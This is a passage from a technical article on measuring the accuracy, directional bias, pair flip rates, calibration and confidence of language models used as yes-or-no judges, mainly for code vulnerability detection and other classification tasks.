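The formulas also assume that the two bell curves have the same width. Cacioli (2026) tested this in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* on three language models, using 168,000 trials of factual discrimination. He plotted z(TPR) against z(FPR) across thresholds, which gives a line with a slope of 1 if the widths are equal. The slopes for the two instruction-tuned models were between 0.52 and 0.63.

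Such a slope matters most for judges with a strong lean. Suppose the slope is 0.6 and the centres of the curves differ by one standard deviation of the negative items. With a high threshold, the judge might say yes to 50% of positives and 16% of negatives, for a d′ of 1.0. With the same evidence and a low enough threshold, it says yes to 93% of each class, and d′ is 0.

A d′ near zero at an FPR of 95%, like DeepSeek-R1's, therefore shows only that the verdicts are useless at that threshold. The model may still have useful evidence, and testing for it requires graded scores, such as the probability the model assigns to each answer.

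The criterion also has no fixed zero. Dong and colleagues point out that c, when calculated from yes-or-no labels, depends on the mix of examples in the test. Suppose a judge flags any function with a suspicion score above 5, and scores within each class have a standard deviation of 1. In one test, the sound functions average 3 and the flawed ones 7, so the midpoint is 5 and c is 0. A second test has trickier sound functions, which average 5. The midpoint is now 6, so c falls to −1 and δ rises from 0 to about +48 points, even though the judge's threshold has not changed.

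For this reason, Dong and colleagues built a test in which a rule calculates how strongly each question supports a yes, with the boundary between yes and no at zero for every model. The questions are about whether a tool would help in a physical situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. A model's criterion on this scale did not consistently predict its c on other benchmarks. A value of c or δ therefore describes a model on a particular test, and a difference between two models is much easier to interpret if both answered the same items.

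### How precise the measures are

Each rate is a share of a limited number of items, so it has a sampling error. For a rate p measured on n items, the variance is p(1 − p)/n. J and δ both combine the same two rates. If the judge's answers in the two classes are independent, both therefore have the same standard error:

√[TPR(1 − TPR)/n + FPR(1 − FPR)/n]

With 314 items per class, DeepSeek-R1's standard error without the hint is 1.6 points. The 95% intervals extend about twice that far on each side, from −2.5 to +3.7 points for J and from +88.5 to +94.7 for δ. For GPT-4.1-mini, they run from −4.4 to +3.0 for J and from −91.6 to −84.2 for δ. Both J intervals include zero, so the data don't demonstrate that either model discriminates, but the δ intervals are far enough from zero to show that both lean. A judge with both rates near 50% would have wider intervals, of about 7.8 points on each side.

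The kernel samples are not fully independent, because each patched sample is a near copy of a vulnerable one. If a judge tends to give both samples in a pair the same verdict, its interval for J is narrower, and its interval for δ wider, than if the samples were independent. Even in the extreme case, DeepSeek-R1's interval for δ would extend only 4.4 points each way.

The interval matters most when J is negative. Mistral's J with the hint is −6.0, but the interval runs from −12.6 to +0.6 if the samples are treated as independent, so the result could be due to chance. If the whole interval were below zero, the lean could not explain it, and reversing the judge's answers would improve them. Laubrock argues that a bias towards one answer shifts the criterion equally for all items, so a sensitivity below chance means that the evidence favours the wrong answer.

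McNemar's test offers a direct check on direction. It ignores the correct verdicts and asks whether the errors split evenly between false alarms and misses:

(false alarms − misses)² / (false alarms + misses)

If the two kinds of error are equally likely, the result exceeds 3.84 only about one time in 20. DeepSeek-R1 had about 300 false alarms and 12 misses without the hint, for a result of 266. GPT-4.1-mini had about 20 false alarms and 296 misses, again counting abstentions as errors, for a result of 241.

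On a balanced set, the difference between the two error counts is the number of items per class times δ, so McNemar's test is a test of whether δ is zero. On an unbalanced set, the test still compares the error counts, but these can differ even when δ is zero. With 90 sound functions and 10 flawed ones, a judge that is right on 80% of each class makes 18 false alarms and 2 misses. McNemar's statistic is 12.8, well above the limit, although δ is 0. The judge flags too many functions in total, but only because there are more sound ones to get wrong.

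### Averages over prompts

A precise δ can still mislead if it is an average. The DFI that Zibaeirad and Vieira publish for each model averages over the questions with and without a hint. Mistral's +77.7 and −53.8 average to +11.9, which looks like a mild lean towards "vulnerable". On the 2025 samples, its values of +59.2 and −67.9 average to −4.4, the closest to zero of all eight models, even though Mistral leaned strongly on both questions.

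The hint lowered Qwen3-Coder's δ from +67.8 to +18.1 on the older samples but raised CodeLlama's from +54.7 to +81.1. An evaluator therefore cannot correct for a prompt by subtracting the same constant from every model's δ.

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) found similar effects in a larger experiment on a different task. They gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. Unsafe requests were the positive class and refusal was the positive answer. The kind of prompt accounted for about 29% of the variation in c that other factors left unexplained, but only 8% of the corresponding variation in d′. Average c was 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering, and all 13 models had a lower c under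 the prompts that stressed refusing.

Three of the study's models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered only 28 to 30 requests for this analysis, too few to estimate d′ precisely. Differences between models were also far larger than differences between prompts. Still, a criterion that changes with the instructions depends on both the model and the prompt, and a table with one value per model omits the prompt's effect.

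### Averages over models

Opposite leanings also cancel when DFI is averaged across models. The eight unmodified models in the kernel-code study had a mean DFI of +3.8 on the older samples and −3.7 on the 2025 samples. The mean absolute DFI, which ignores direction, was 50.6 points on the older samples, so a mean near zero does not show that the models judge kernel code without a lean.

Absolute values need a reference point because chance alone makes them positive. Judges that flipped a fair coin for each of 628 samples would have a mean absolute δ of about 3 points, so 50.6 is far outside what chance produces. The 50.6 still uses Mistral's +11.9, which is an average across questions, and taking its absolute value doesn't undo that averaging. If each question counts separately, the mean absolute value rises to 57.3.

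Pooling can also make an effect look more general than it is. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the pooled false-alarm rate rose from 39% to 60%, but the five judges differed widely. Qwen3-next-80b rose from 58% to 96%, while Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 22% to 30% and Claude Opus 4.7 from 26% to 37%. Only Gemma-3-27b, which rose from 37% to 58%, was close to the pooled figures.

### Abstentions

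Zibaeirad and Vieira define their index in terms of true and false verdicts, but the published values count abstentions as errors. This pulls δ towards zero. If a judge answers the same share of items in both classes, then:

published δ = coverage × δ among answered items

One of their fine-tuned models, Llama 3.1 trained on the Devign dataset, gave a usable verdict on only 4.1% of the older samples. Its DFI was −3.7, the closest to zero of all 23 models on those samples. But if coverage was equal in the two classes, the index could not have gone beyond 4.1 in either direction, so −3.7 is close to the strongest lean the scoring allowed. The model correctly flagged none of the vulnerable samples. These results are consistent with a model that rarely gives a usable verdict and answers "safe" when it does.

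Qwen3-4B is a less extreme case. Its coverage was 36.9% and its DFI was −26.9, so δ among the answered items was about −73 under the same assumption of equal coverage. After fine-tuning on Devign, its coverage was 93.8% and its DFI was −90.9, so δ among the answered items was about −97. Most of the apparent 64-point change in its lean could therefore come from the model answering more often.

Unequal coverage can also produce an apparent directional bias when the verdicts themselves have none. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of the items it answers in each class, but answers every patched sample and only half of the vulnerable ones. If abstentions count as errors, its TPR is 40%, its TNR is 80% and its δ is −40 points. However, a user who sends every abstention to a human reviewer would not treat those abstentions as verdicts of "safe". Leaving abstentions out of the calculation could let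 a judge score well by answering only the easy items.

Coverage can also depend on the prompt. In *From Lab to Reality*, the scores with and without unusable answers differed most for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The two scores were nearly the same for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite and Mistral-Small-24B. A single coverage figure for a whole study would not show these differences.

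An evaluator should report TPR, TNR and coverage for each model under each prompt before calculating any average. Coverage should be reported separately for each class, along with the number of items in that class. Readers can then calculate J, δ, d′ and c, with or without the abstentions, and see whether an average near zero comes from balanced judges or from judges that lean in opposite directions.

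## Matched pairs and flip rates

Matched pairs test whether a judge's verdict depends on the feature that makes an item positive. TPR and FPR do not show this, because they describe the positive and negative items as two separate groups. A matched pair consists of two nearly identical items with opposite correct answers, such as a function before and after its security fix. A judge that detects the flaw will change its verdict between the two. The function's subject and coding style stay almost the same, so a judge that relies on features like these will tend to repeat its verdict.

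### How researchers build pairs, and what spoils them

Pairs of code usually come from a project's change history. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, introduced scoring whole pairs of code with PrimeVul, a dataset of C and C++ functions. As in the kernel test, the version before a security fix counts as vulnerable and the version after it as sound. The two versions had to share at least 80% of their text, which gave 5,480 pairs. Some vulnerable functions have no partner, for example because the fix deleted them.

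A pair is useful only if the change turns a flawed function into a sound one. If a fix alters only the spacing, both versions have the same correct answer, and a judge that rightly gives the same verdict twice gets no credit. Ding and colleagues therefore stripped out spaces, tabs and line breaks and discarded any function whose two versions then matched. This filter doesn't remove pairs that differ only in a reworded comment or a renamed variable, which is one reason Zibaeirad and Vieira had people read the kernel samples.

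Wrong labels are a bigger problem. A security fix often changes several functions when only one had the flaw, and many datasets label all of them vulnerable. PrimeVul labels a function vulnerable only if it was the only one the fix changed or if the official description of the flaw points to it. When Ding and colleagues checked samples of 50 functions by hand, 86% to 92% of the labels from these rules were right, compared with only 36% in VulnPatchPairs, an earlier set of pairs.

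On a set like that, even a perfect judge would get both members right in only about 36% of pairs, because it would correctly clear both members in the rest. Cichoń and Dmitruk included VulnPatchPairs among their six sets, and their seven commercially served models got both members right in 8% to 15% of its pairs, which is still low against a ceiling of about 36%. That ceiling comes from a sample of 50, so it could be off by 13 points either way. A stronger check is to run the program and trigger the flaw. Of the 5,705 pairs that Cichoń and Dmitruk pooled for their own set, 1,541 were confirmed this way.

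Ding and colleagues concede that missing context can make a pair undecidable. It can also produce a correct verdict for the wrong reason. Li and colleagues describe a vulnerable function in which a model objected to a line that assumes a message is at least 12 bytes long. The assumption was valid, and the real flaw was elsewhere. The verdict still counts as a hit, but the patched version contains the same line, so the same objection there would produce a false alarm.

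Length can also reveal the answer, because most fixes add code. The patched version was longer in 87.5% of Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs, so anyone given both versions could be right that often by always labelling the shorter one as flawed. Their models were given one function at a time and could not make this comparison. *TREAT* (2025), a framework for testing code models, gives the model both versions of a PrimeVul pair together, and the model returns two labels. This task is closer to choosing between two versions than to judging one, so its scores are not comparable with those from separate verdicts.

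### The four outcomes

Two verdicts on a pair can combine in four ways:

| Outcome | Verdict on the positive member | Verdict on the negative member |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | Yes | No |
| Both called positive | Yes | Yes |
| Both called negative | No | No |
| Both reversed | No | Yes |

If every item gets a verdict, the shares of the four outcomes add up to 100%, and the class rates follow from them. The positive member gets a yes in "both right" and "both called positive", and the negative member gets one in "both called positive" and "both reversed":

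TPR = both right + both called positive

FPR = both called positive + both reversed

TNR = both right + both called negative

Subtracting FPR from TPR gives discrimination, and subtracting TNR from TPR gives the directional index:

J = both right − both reversed

δ = both called positive − both called negative

The pair flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict differs between the two members:

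pair flip rate = both right + both reversed

J therefore depends only on the pairs where the verdict changes, and δ only on the pairs where it stays the same.

Three hypothetical judges, each with an accuracy of 50%, show what the pair flip rate adds. The first decides by coin toss. The second always answers yes. The third answers yes to every function that manages memory and no to every other function, and half the pairs are about memory.

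| | Coin (on average) | Always yes | Goes by subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Both called positive | 25% | 100% | 50% |
| Both called negative | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| Both reversed | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| J | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| δ | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Pair flip rate | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The judge that decides by subject reads the code and answers consistently, but its answer never changes in response to the fix. Its TPR and FPR are both 50%, like the coin's, so J, δ, d′ and c are also the same for the two judges. An evaluator with only those measures would conclude that it guesses. A judge that has collapsed on most but not all items would have a pair flip rate slightly above zero.

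### What class rates leave open

An evaluator who has only TPR and FPR can calculate J and δ but not the pair flip rate. The two measures do set limits on it. The sum of "both right" and "both reversed" cannot be smaller than the difference between them. In the same way, the pairs with a repeated verdict must make up at least |δ| of the total. So:

|J| ≤ pair flip rate ≤ 1 − |δ|

In Zibaeirad and Vieira's study, DeepSeek-R1 answered every older kernel sample without the hint, with a J of 0.6 points and a δ of 91.6 points. Its pair flip rate was therefore between 0.6% and 8.4%, or about 2 to 26 of the 314 pairs. At the lower end, the model would have got about two pairs right and reversed none. At the upper end, it would have got about 14 right and reversed about 12, much as if it had judged the two versions in each pair independently.

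For a judge with a weaker lean, the limits are too wide to be much use. Llama 3.1 had a TPR of 31.2% and an FPR of 31.8% on the same samples, which allows any pair flip rate from 0.6% to 63%. Cichoń and Dmitruk attribute the near-chance scores on this test to models that answer the same way for both members of a pair. The published rates are enough to prove this for DeepSeek-R1 but not for Llama 3.1. Studies that use matched pairs should therefore report how many pairs had each of the four outcomes.

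### What pair scores have shown since PrimeVul

Ding and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading models at the time, on 564 PrimeVul pairs. GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning did best, getting both members right in 12.9% of pairs. Random guessing got both right in 22.7%, so the researchers concluded that GPT-4 did no better than chance.

GPT-4 probably had a little skill, even though it scored below random guessing on "both right". It got 73 pairs right and reversed 47, for a J of 4.6 points. If the direction of each change were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The random guesses got 128 pairs right and reversed 139. GPT-4 got fewer pairs right because it changed its verdict within a pair much less often.

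The same comparison makes the benefit of step-by-step reasoning look smaller. With two worked examples instead of reasoning, GPT-4 got both verdicts right in only 5.1% of pairs, so reasoning seems to have more than doubled its score. But reasoning also raised the reversed share from 1.8% to 8.3%, and J rose only from 3.4 to 4.6 points. For GPT-3.5, reasoning raised the share of pairs with both verdicts right from 5.7% to 6.2%, but J fell from 3.0 to 0.7 points.

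Cichoń and Dmitruk use J, which they call the "net score", as their main correction to pair scores. The table shows five of their models on 1,000 pairs from the pooled set, with J and δ in percentage points.

| Model | Both right | Both called positive | Both called negative | Both reversed | J | δ | Pair flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | +21.7 | +35.1 | 29.1% |
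| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | +15.8 | +26.2 | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | +9.5 | +20.6 | 31.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | +9.2 | +76.8 | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | +6.8 | −4.2 | 13.6% |

Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, gets both members of a pair right more often than Claude Opus 4.8. But it also gets both wrong nearly six times as often, so its J is lower. When Opus gives the two members different verdicts, both are correct about 90% of the time, compared with 65% for Qwen3-8B.

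Qwen3-Coder behaves much like the hypothetical judge that judges by subject. Its δ is near zero, yet it gives both functions the same verdict in 86% of pairs. Random verdicts with its actual yes-rate of 48% would be the same in only about half. GPT-5.2 has almost the same pair flip rate, but nearly all its repeated verdicts are "vulnerable".

Cichoń and Dmitruk found the same pattern in most models. They compared each of 68 models with a random judge that had the same yes-rate, and 64 gave both members of a pair the same answer more often than the random judge would. Three of the other four flagged everything. For 37 of the 68, the interval for J included zero. They conclude that the text common to both members determines the verdict. That fits most of the models but is too strong for the 30 whose J was clearly above zero, including Opus.

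The four outcomes also give the correct sampling error for J, because each pair contributes +1, −1 or 0:

standard error of J = √[(pair flip rate − J²)/number of pairs]

For Qwen3-Coder this is 1.1 points. Treating the two classes as independent samples would give 2.2, so an evaluator who ignores the pairing could miss a small but real difference.

Single models with a plain prompt have improved only slightly on PrimeVul's own pairs since 2024. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested seven models on 200 of those pairs, and the models got both members right in 7% to 18% of them. Their survey of other studies includes one much higher result, in which a system of several agents that first writes out how the code should behave got both members right in 64% of 435 PrimeVul pairs. Even if that system reversed all the remaining pairs, its J would be 28 points, higher than that of any model in the table.

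### Other meanings of "flip rate"

Researchers also use "flip rate" for changes of verdict that don't involve matched pairs. Whether a flip is good depends on whether the correct answer changed.

| What the evaluator changes | Correct answer | What a flip means |
|---|---|---|
| The item, to its partner in a matched pair | Changes | Good if both verdicts are right, bad if both are reversed |
| The order or wording of the prompt, but not its meaning | Stays the same | Bad: an irrelevant detail affected the verdict |
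| Nothing: the judge gets the same prompt again | Stays the same | Bad: the verdict is unstable |
| The conversation: a user objects to the verdict | Stays the same | Good if the original verdict was wrong, bad if it was right |

A verdict that changes after a prompt is reordered or reworded might also have changed if the original prompt had been repeated. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) had judges choose the better of two answers, then changed one detail, for instance by swapping the answers or adding a fake citation. They also sent every original prompt twice, and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed with the altered prompt. If 12% of verdicts change after a swap and 4% change on repetition, the swap accounts for about 8 percentage points.

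Even in this design, a flip is sometimes correct. In one test, Lukassen and colleagues broke the reasoning in the better answer, which made the other answer the better one. A judge that kept its verdict had missed the damage, so they counted unchanged verdicts as failures.

An evaluator who rewords questions has to decide what counts as a flip. If the rewording reverses the question, a consistent judge's answer changes, for example from "yes" to "no", while its verdict stays the same. Counting changed answers would wrongly record this as a flip.

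Pushback is the hardest case to score, because the total number of flips doesn't show whether the judge's verdicts got better or worse. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of items and gives in whenever a user disagrees. Its accuracy falls to 20% if the user objects to every verdict, but rises to 100% if the user objects only to the wrong ones. The evaluator therefore has to count right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes separately, and note whether each objection contained an argument or only disagreement. An objection with a sound argument is new evidence, and a good judge should respond to it.

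### One bias score made of two factors

A common measure of bias in multiple-choice tests is how unevenly a model's answers fall on the letters A, B, C and D. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) shows that this measure combines a flip rate with a lean. The paper's method is to ask each question once for every rotation of its options, so that each option appears once under each letter. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the content of the model's chosen option changes between rotations.

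If a model sticks with the same content, its answers fall once on each letter and add no unevenness. All the unevenness comes from questions that flip. Ok and colleagues call the standard deviation of the letter shares among those questions the positional skew, and they prove that:

standard deviation of letter shares over all answers = flip rate × positional skew

Suppose one model flips on 20% of four-option questions and always answers A on those. A second model flips on 80% and answers A 44% of the time on those. Both answer A about 40% of the time overall, and the standard deviation of the four letters' shares is about 0.087 for both. But the first model has a strong letter preference on a few questions, while the second is unstable on most of them.

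By this measure, a judge that always answers "A" flips on every question, because a different option is under A each time. The same judge has a pair flip rate of zero if the options in the matched pairs stay in a fixed order.

Ok and colleagues measured flip rate and accuracy for 41 open-weight models on 12 benchmarks. The rank correlation between the two was −0.95, so the more accurate models changed their answers much less. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because a question that flips must have a wrong answer in at least one rotation. A model with 95% accuracy on four-option questions can therefore flip on at most 20% of them. The correlation persisted where this limit had no effect and when the researchers measured accuracy and flip rate on different questions. The models came from families such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 and had at most 72 billion parameters, so the correlation may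 differ for the leading models of 2026.

Despite this strong correlation, Ok and colleagues warn against using stability as a substitute for accuracy when no correct answers are available, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. They tested a method that asks each question with its options in original and reversed order and combines the probabilities. It removed about a third of the flips and raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by 6.2 points. In about nine out of ten of these newly stable errors, the model gave the wrong option it had already chosen most often.

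## Telling uncertainty from a fixed answer

A judge that answers yes to every item may be close to 50% confident in every answer or close to 100%. The verdicts are the same in both cases, so TPR, FPR and every measure computed only from those rates are the same too. The evaluator needs to know which case applies, because low-confidence items can be sent to a person, whereas high confidence gives no sign that anything is wrong. The judge's scores may even be informative, with only the threshold badly placed.

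The missing information is in the probabilities behind the answer. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A setting called temperature controls how the program picks one. At temperature 1, it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and at temperature 0, it always takes the most probable one (greedy decoding). For a yes-or-no answer, greedy decoding amounts to a fixed threshold of 0.5, as Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds*. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.52 on every item will therefore answer yes every time, as will one that gives 0.99.

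### What temperature 0 does to a slight preference

At temperature 1, the model with a 0.52 probability of "yes" outputs "yes" for about 52% of both positives and negatives, so its directional index δ is +4 points. The model with a probability of 0.99 has a δ of +98. At temperature 0, both have a δ of +100. At temperatures between 0 and 1, the program divides the log-odds of "yes" by the temperature. For a probability of 0.52, a temperature of 0.1 raises the log-odds from 0.08 to 0.8, so the model outputs "yes" 69% of the time and has a δ of +38.

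Zibaeirad and Vieira tested only temperature 0. They concede that a higher temperature could in principle reduce the DFI, but argue that temperature 0 simply makes the lean as visible as possible. As evidence, they point out that the leans far exceed plausible random variation and persist on the 2025 samples.

Neither reason is conclusive. Random variation scatters repeated runs around an average, whereas temperature changes the average itself. On 628 samples at temperature 1, the model that gives one verdict a probability of 0.52 would have a δ between about −4 and +12 in 95% of runs, far from +100. A slight preference would also persist on new samples as reliably as a strong one, because greedy decoding turns both into the same verdict.

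The direction of a lean is more reliable than its size, but it can also change with temperature. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 on 60% of a balanced set and 0.01 on the rest. Its δ is +20 at temperature 0 and −38 at temperature 1. Without a hint, DeepSeek-R1 said yes to 96% of the older kernel samples, which leaves little room for such a reversal. If it answered in a single token, its δ at temperature 1 could not be below about −4.

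Other studies of temperature mostly concern graded scores. *CyclicJudge* (2026) argues that a higher temperature adds noise to single scores but leaves a judge's systematic offset roughly unchanged. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 items five times at each of three temperatures. The typical spread of its scores for the same item rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, but the rank correlation between its average scores and the true levels stayed near 0.88. A graded score can vary between 6 and 8 while its average stays the same, so these results do not show what happens to a yes-or-no verdict.

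Repeating the same prompt at temperature 0 does not test confidence either. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) attributes the remaining variation to rounding in the graphics processors, which can change a verdict only when the two answers are almost tied. Some models do not offer the setting. Kimi K2.6, for example, rejects requests with temperature 0, according to *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026).

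### Getting a score for each item

If the model's provider reports token probabilities, the evaluator can calculate a score from a single answer:

p(yes) = probability of "yes" / (probability of "yes" + probability of "no")

In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) add up the probabilities of all the tokens that express each answer before they take this ratio. The evaluator should also record the denominator, which is the total probability of the two answers. If it is only 5%, the model would usually write something else, and the ratio describes an answer it seldom gives.

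If the provider reports no probabilities, the evaluator can send each prompt several times at temperature 1 and use the share of yes answers instead. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* checked this substitute on two open-weight models. The sampled shares matched the token probabilities for Nemotron but were slightly more extreme for Qwen, as if the temperature had been 0.90.

Sampling ten answers per item is enough to separate the extreme cases. A model with a 0.99 probability of answering yes gives ten yes answers in a row 90% of the time, while a model with a probability of 0.52 does so about once in 700 attempts. Telling 0.52 from 0.50 on a single item would take about 2,500 answers. Wienholt and colleagues consider repeated sampling impractical for most applications, but an audit needs it only once. Ten answers for each of the older kernel samples would mean 6,280 requests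 per prompt.

A model that reasons before it answers needs a different procedure, because the probability of its final word depends on the reasoning it has written. Once it has concluded that a function is flawed, it may give "yes" a probability of 0.99, even if it would reach the opposite conclusion in half of its responses. The evaluator should therefore sample whole responses, including the reasoning, and count the verdicts. Wienholt and colleagues expect reasoning to skew the final probabilities heavily, though they did not test this.

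Some evidence suggests that reasoning makes scores less useful. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, turning on thinking mode in the two open-weight models roughly halved the scale that links their moral stance to their answer, so the same difference in stance produced about twice the difference in preference. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), judges that used the probability-weighted average of all possible scores were more accurate without written reasoning in 30 of 40 cases.

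### Testing the scores

The evaluator should plot the scores separately for positives and negatives, preferably as log-odds. On an ordinary scale, 0.99 and 0.9999 look the same, but in log-odds they are about as far apart as 0.5 and 0.99. A judge whose scores look fixed on an ordinary scale may vary a great deal in log-odds.

The next step is to measure whether this variation follows the correct answers, usually with the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots TPR against FPR at every threshold. The AUC is also the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative, with ties counting as half. Suppose three flawed functions score 0.97, 0.95 and 0.90, and three sound ones score 0.96, 0.85 and 0.80. At temperature 0, the judge outputs yes for all six, but the flawed function scores higher in seven of the nine pairings of a flawed function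 with a sound one, so the AUC is 0.78.

A judge with no information has an expected AUC of 0.5. With 314 items in each class, its measured AUC would usually fall between 0.455 and 0.545 by chance. Calculating an AUC from yes-or-no verdicts adds nothing, because most pairings are then ties and the result is the balanced accuracy, (1 + J)/2.

A model may have relevant information even when the AUC for its p(yes) is low. Gulati and Wunder had three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters judge their own answers to mathematics problems, and trained a classifier on the models' internal activations. When a reviewer could check only the most suspicious 5% of answers, selecting them with the classifier caught more of the errors than selecting them by p(yes), by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points across six settings. The classifier learned from labelled answers, so this shows that the activations contain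 usable information, but not that the models use it in their verdicts.

AUC measures only ranking, so it is 0.5 for both the model with 0.52 and the one with 0.99. Calibration can distinguish them. A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match how often items are positive. For example, 80% of the items it rates at 80% should be positive. On a balanced set, where half the items are positive, 0.52 is 2 points too high and 0.99 is 49 points too high. A score of 0.50 on every item would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling the items apart.

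The evaluator should check calibration separately for yes and no verdicts, since errors in opposite directions can cancel. For example, a judge that is 90% confident in every verdict looks perfectly calibrated overall if it is right on 80% of its yes verdicts and on all of an equal number of no verdicts. Averaging p(yes) separately over the positives and over the negatives also helps. The sum of the two averages, minus 1, is the δ to expect at temperature 1, which is 0 for a calibrated judge on a balanced set. A judge calibrated for actual use, where flaws are rare, would fail this check on a balanced set, so the evaluator has to state the prevalence.

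A model can rank its answers well and still be poorly calibrated. On the multiple-choice questions in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), Microsoft-Decision-1 gave correct answers a higher probability than incorrect ones 81% of the time, but its probabilities differed from its accuracy by an average of 33 percentage points.

The last test is to let the judge abstain, either by offering "cannot tell" as an answer or by withholding verdicts with scores near 0.5. Withholding every verdict that scores between 0.4 and 0.6 removes all the verdicts from the model with 0.52 and none from the model with 0.99. The rheumatology study withheld answers with a probability below 0.90. Gemma 4 12B then answered 47% of 172 questions in Spanish and was right on 85% of those. The same rule withheld 37 answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna because its probabilities were too low for its accuracy,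 and only three of those answers were wrong. Abstention therefore depends on calibration too, and a judge that often abstains may simply have a strict cut-off.

### Four judges at 50%

The table applies these tests to four hypothetical judges on a balanced set. The coin-tosser samples its answers, and the other three use temperature 0 except where noted. The informed judge's scores have an AUC of 0.80, but its threshold is badly placed. If its scores in the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, d′ = √2 × z(AUC) = 1.19. The sampling and calibration rows also assume that its scores are log-odds with a standard deviation of 1 within each class.

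| | Coin-tosser | Barely leaning | Confident | Informed, bad threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(yes) | 0.50 on every item | 0.52 on every item | 0.99 on every item | Varies, nearly always above 0.5 |
| TPR | 50% | 100% | 100% | 99.98% |
| FPR | 50% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50.5% |
| δ | 0 | +100 | +100 | +99 |
| δ at temperature 1 | 0 | +4 | +98 | +84 |
| Average p(yes) minus share of positives | 0 | +2 points | +49 points | +42 points |
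| AUC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy at the best threshold | 50% | 50% | 50% | 72% |

At temperature 0, accuracy and δ distinguish only the coin-tosser from the other judges. Sampling then identifies the barely leaning judge, and AUC identifies the informed one. The barely leaning judge may be working correctly, since a judge with no information may have good reason to give the same answer every time.

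Wienholt and colleagues found a real judge with informative scores and a badly placed threshold. They used MedGemma-27B, a Google model adapted to medicine, to judge whether chest X-rays were free of abnormalities. At the default threshold, its verdict was no for every image, so its TPR was 0% and its TNR was 100%. But its scores had an AUC of 0.921. With a threshold of 0.005, chosen on separate images, TPR rose to 94.5% and TNR fell to 69.6%.

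The same model had the opposite bias, toward yes, when asked whether an X-ray showed a support device, such as a tube or pacemaker. It answered yes for 99.4% of the images with a device and 89.2% of those without one. A threshold of 0.899 changed these rates to 74.0% and 18.1%. But for glaucoma in photographs of the eye, the model's AUC was 0.494, so its scores showed no sign of information that a better threshold could use.

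Models built to return probabilities can have the same problem. Wienholt and colleagues cite a benchmark of Jev, a proprietary model that returns a decision and its probability instead of text. On 37 datasets, Jev's probabilities ranked cases well, but a threshold of 0.5 divided the cases poorly.

### What verdicts alone can rule out

Zibaeirad and Vieira published verdicts without probabilities. *From Lab to Reality* did the same, and used temperature 0. An evaluator therefore cannot calculate the AUC of the models in either study. But unless a judge always gives the same verdict, its few exceptions contain some information about its scores.

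Without the hint, DeepSeek-R1 flagged 95.5% of the patched kernel samples. With a d′ of 1.19, like that of the informed judge in the table, it would have missed fewer than one of the 314 vulnerable samples, but it missed 12. Its measured d′ is 0.07 with a standard error of about 0.18, so 1.19 is more than six standard errors away. The upper end of the 95% interval is about 0.42, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.62.

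GPT-4.1-mini provides similar evidence, though its bias runs in the opposite direction. A judge with a d′ of 1.19 and the same FPR (6.4%) would have caught about 116 of the vulnerable samples, but GPT-4.1-mini caught about 18.

These limits assume bell curves of equal width, an assumption that did not hold for the two instruction-tuned models Cacioli tested. If DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.6, like theirs, its TPR and FPR would be consistent with an AUC of about 0.74. Its verdicts therefore make substantial hidden knowledge unlikely only if the curves have equal width. If it had flagged all 628 samples, its verdicts would give no useful limit even under that assumption.

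### Stated probabilities and decisions

When token probabilities are unavailable, an evaluator can ask the model how likely a flaw is, but the answer is also generated text and may not reflect what determines the verdict. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, using Llama-4 Scout, the full DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning. The models judged 200 cases, five times each, in four medical tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. In one conversation, the model estimated the probability of a condition, and in a separate one, it chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

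If a model's stated probability contains everything the model uses about the patient's condition, adding its decision should not improve a prediction of the true diagnosis based on that probability. Suppose a model gives many patients a 30% probability of illness but diagnoses only some of them. If the diagnosed patients turn out to be ill more often than the others, the decision contains information that the stated probability lacks. Yamin and colleagues found such information in all 16 combinations of model and task.

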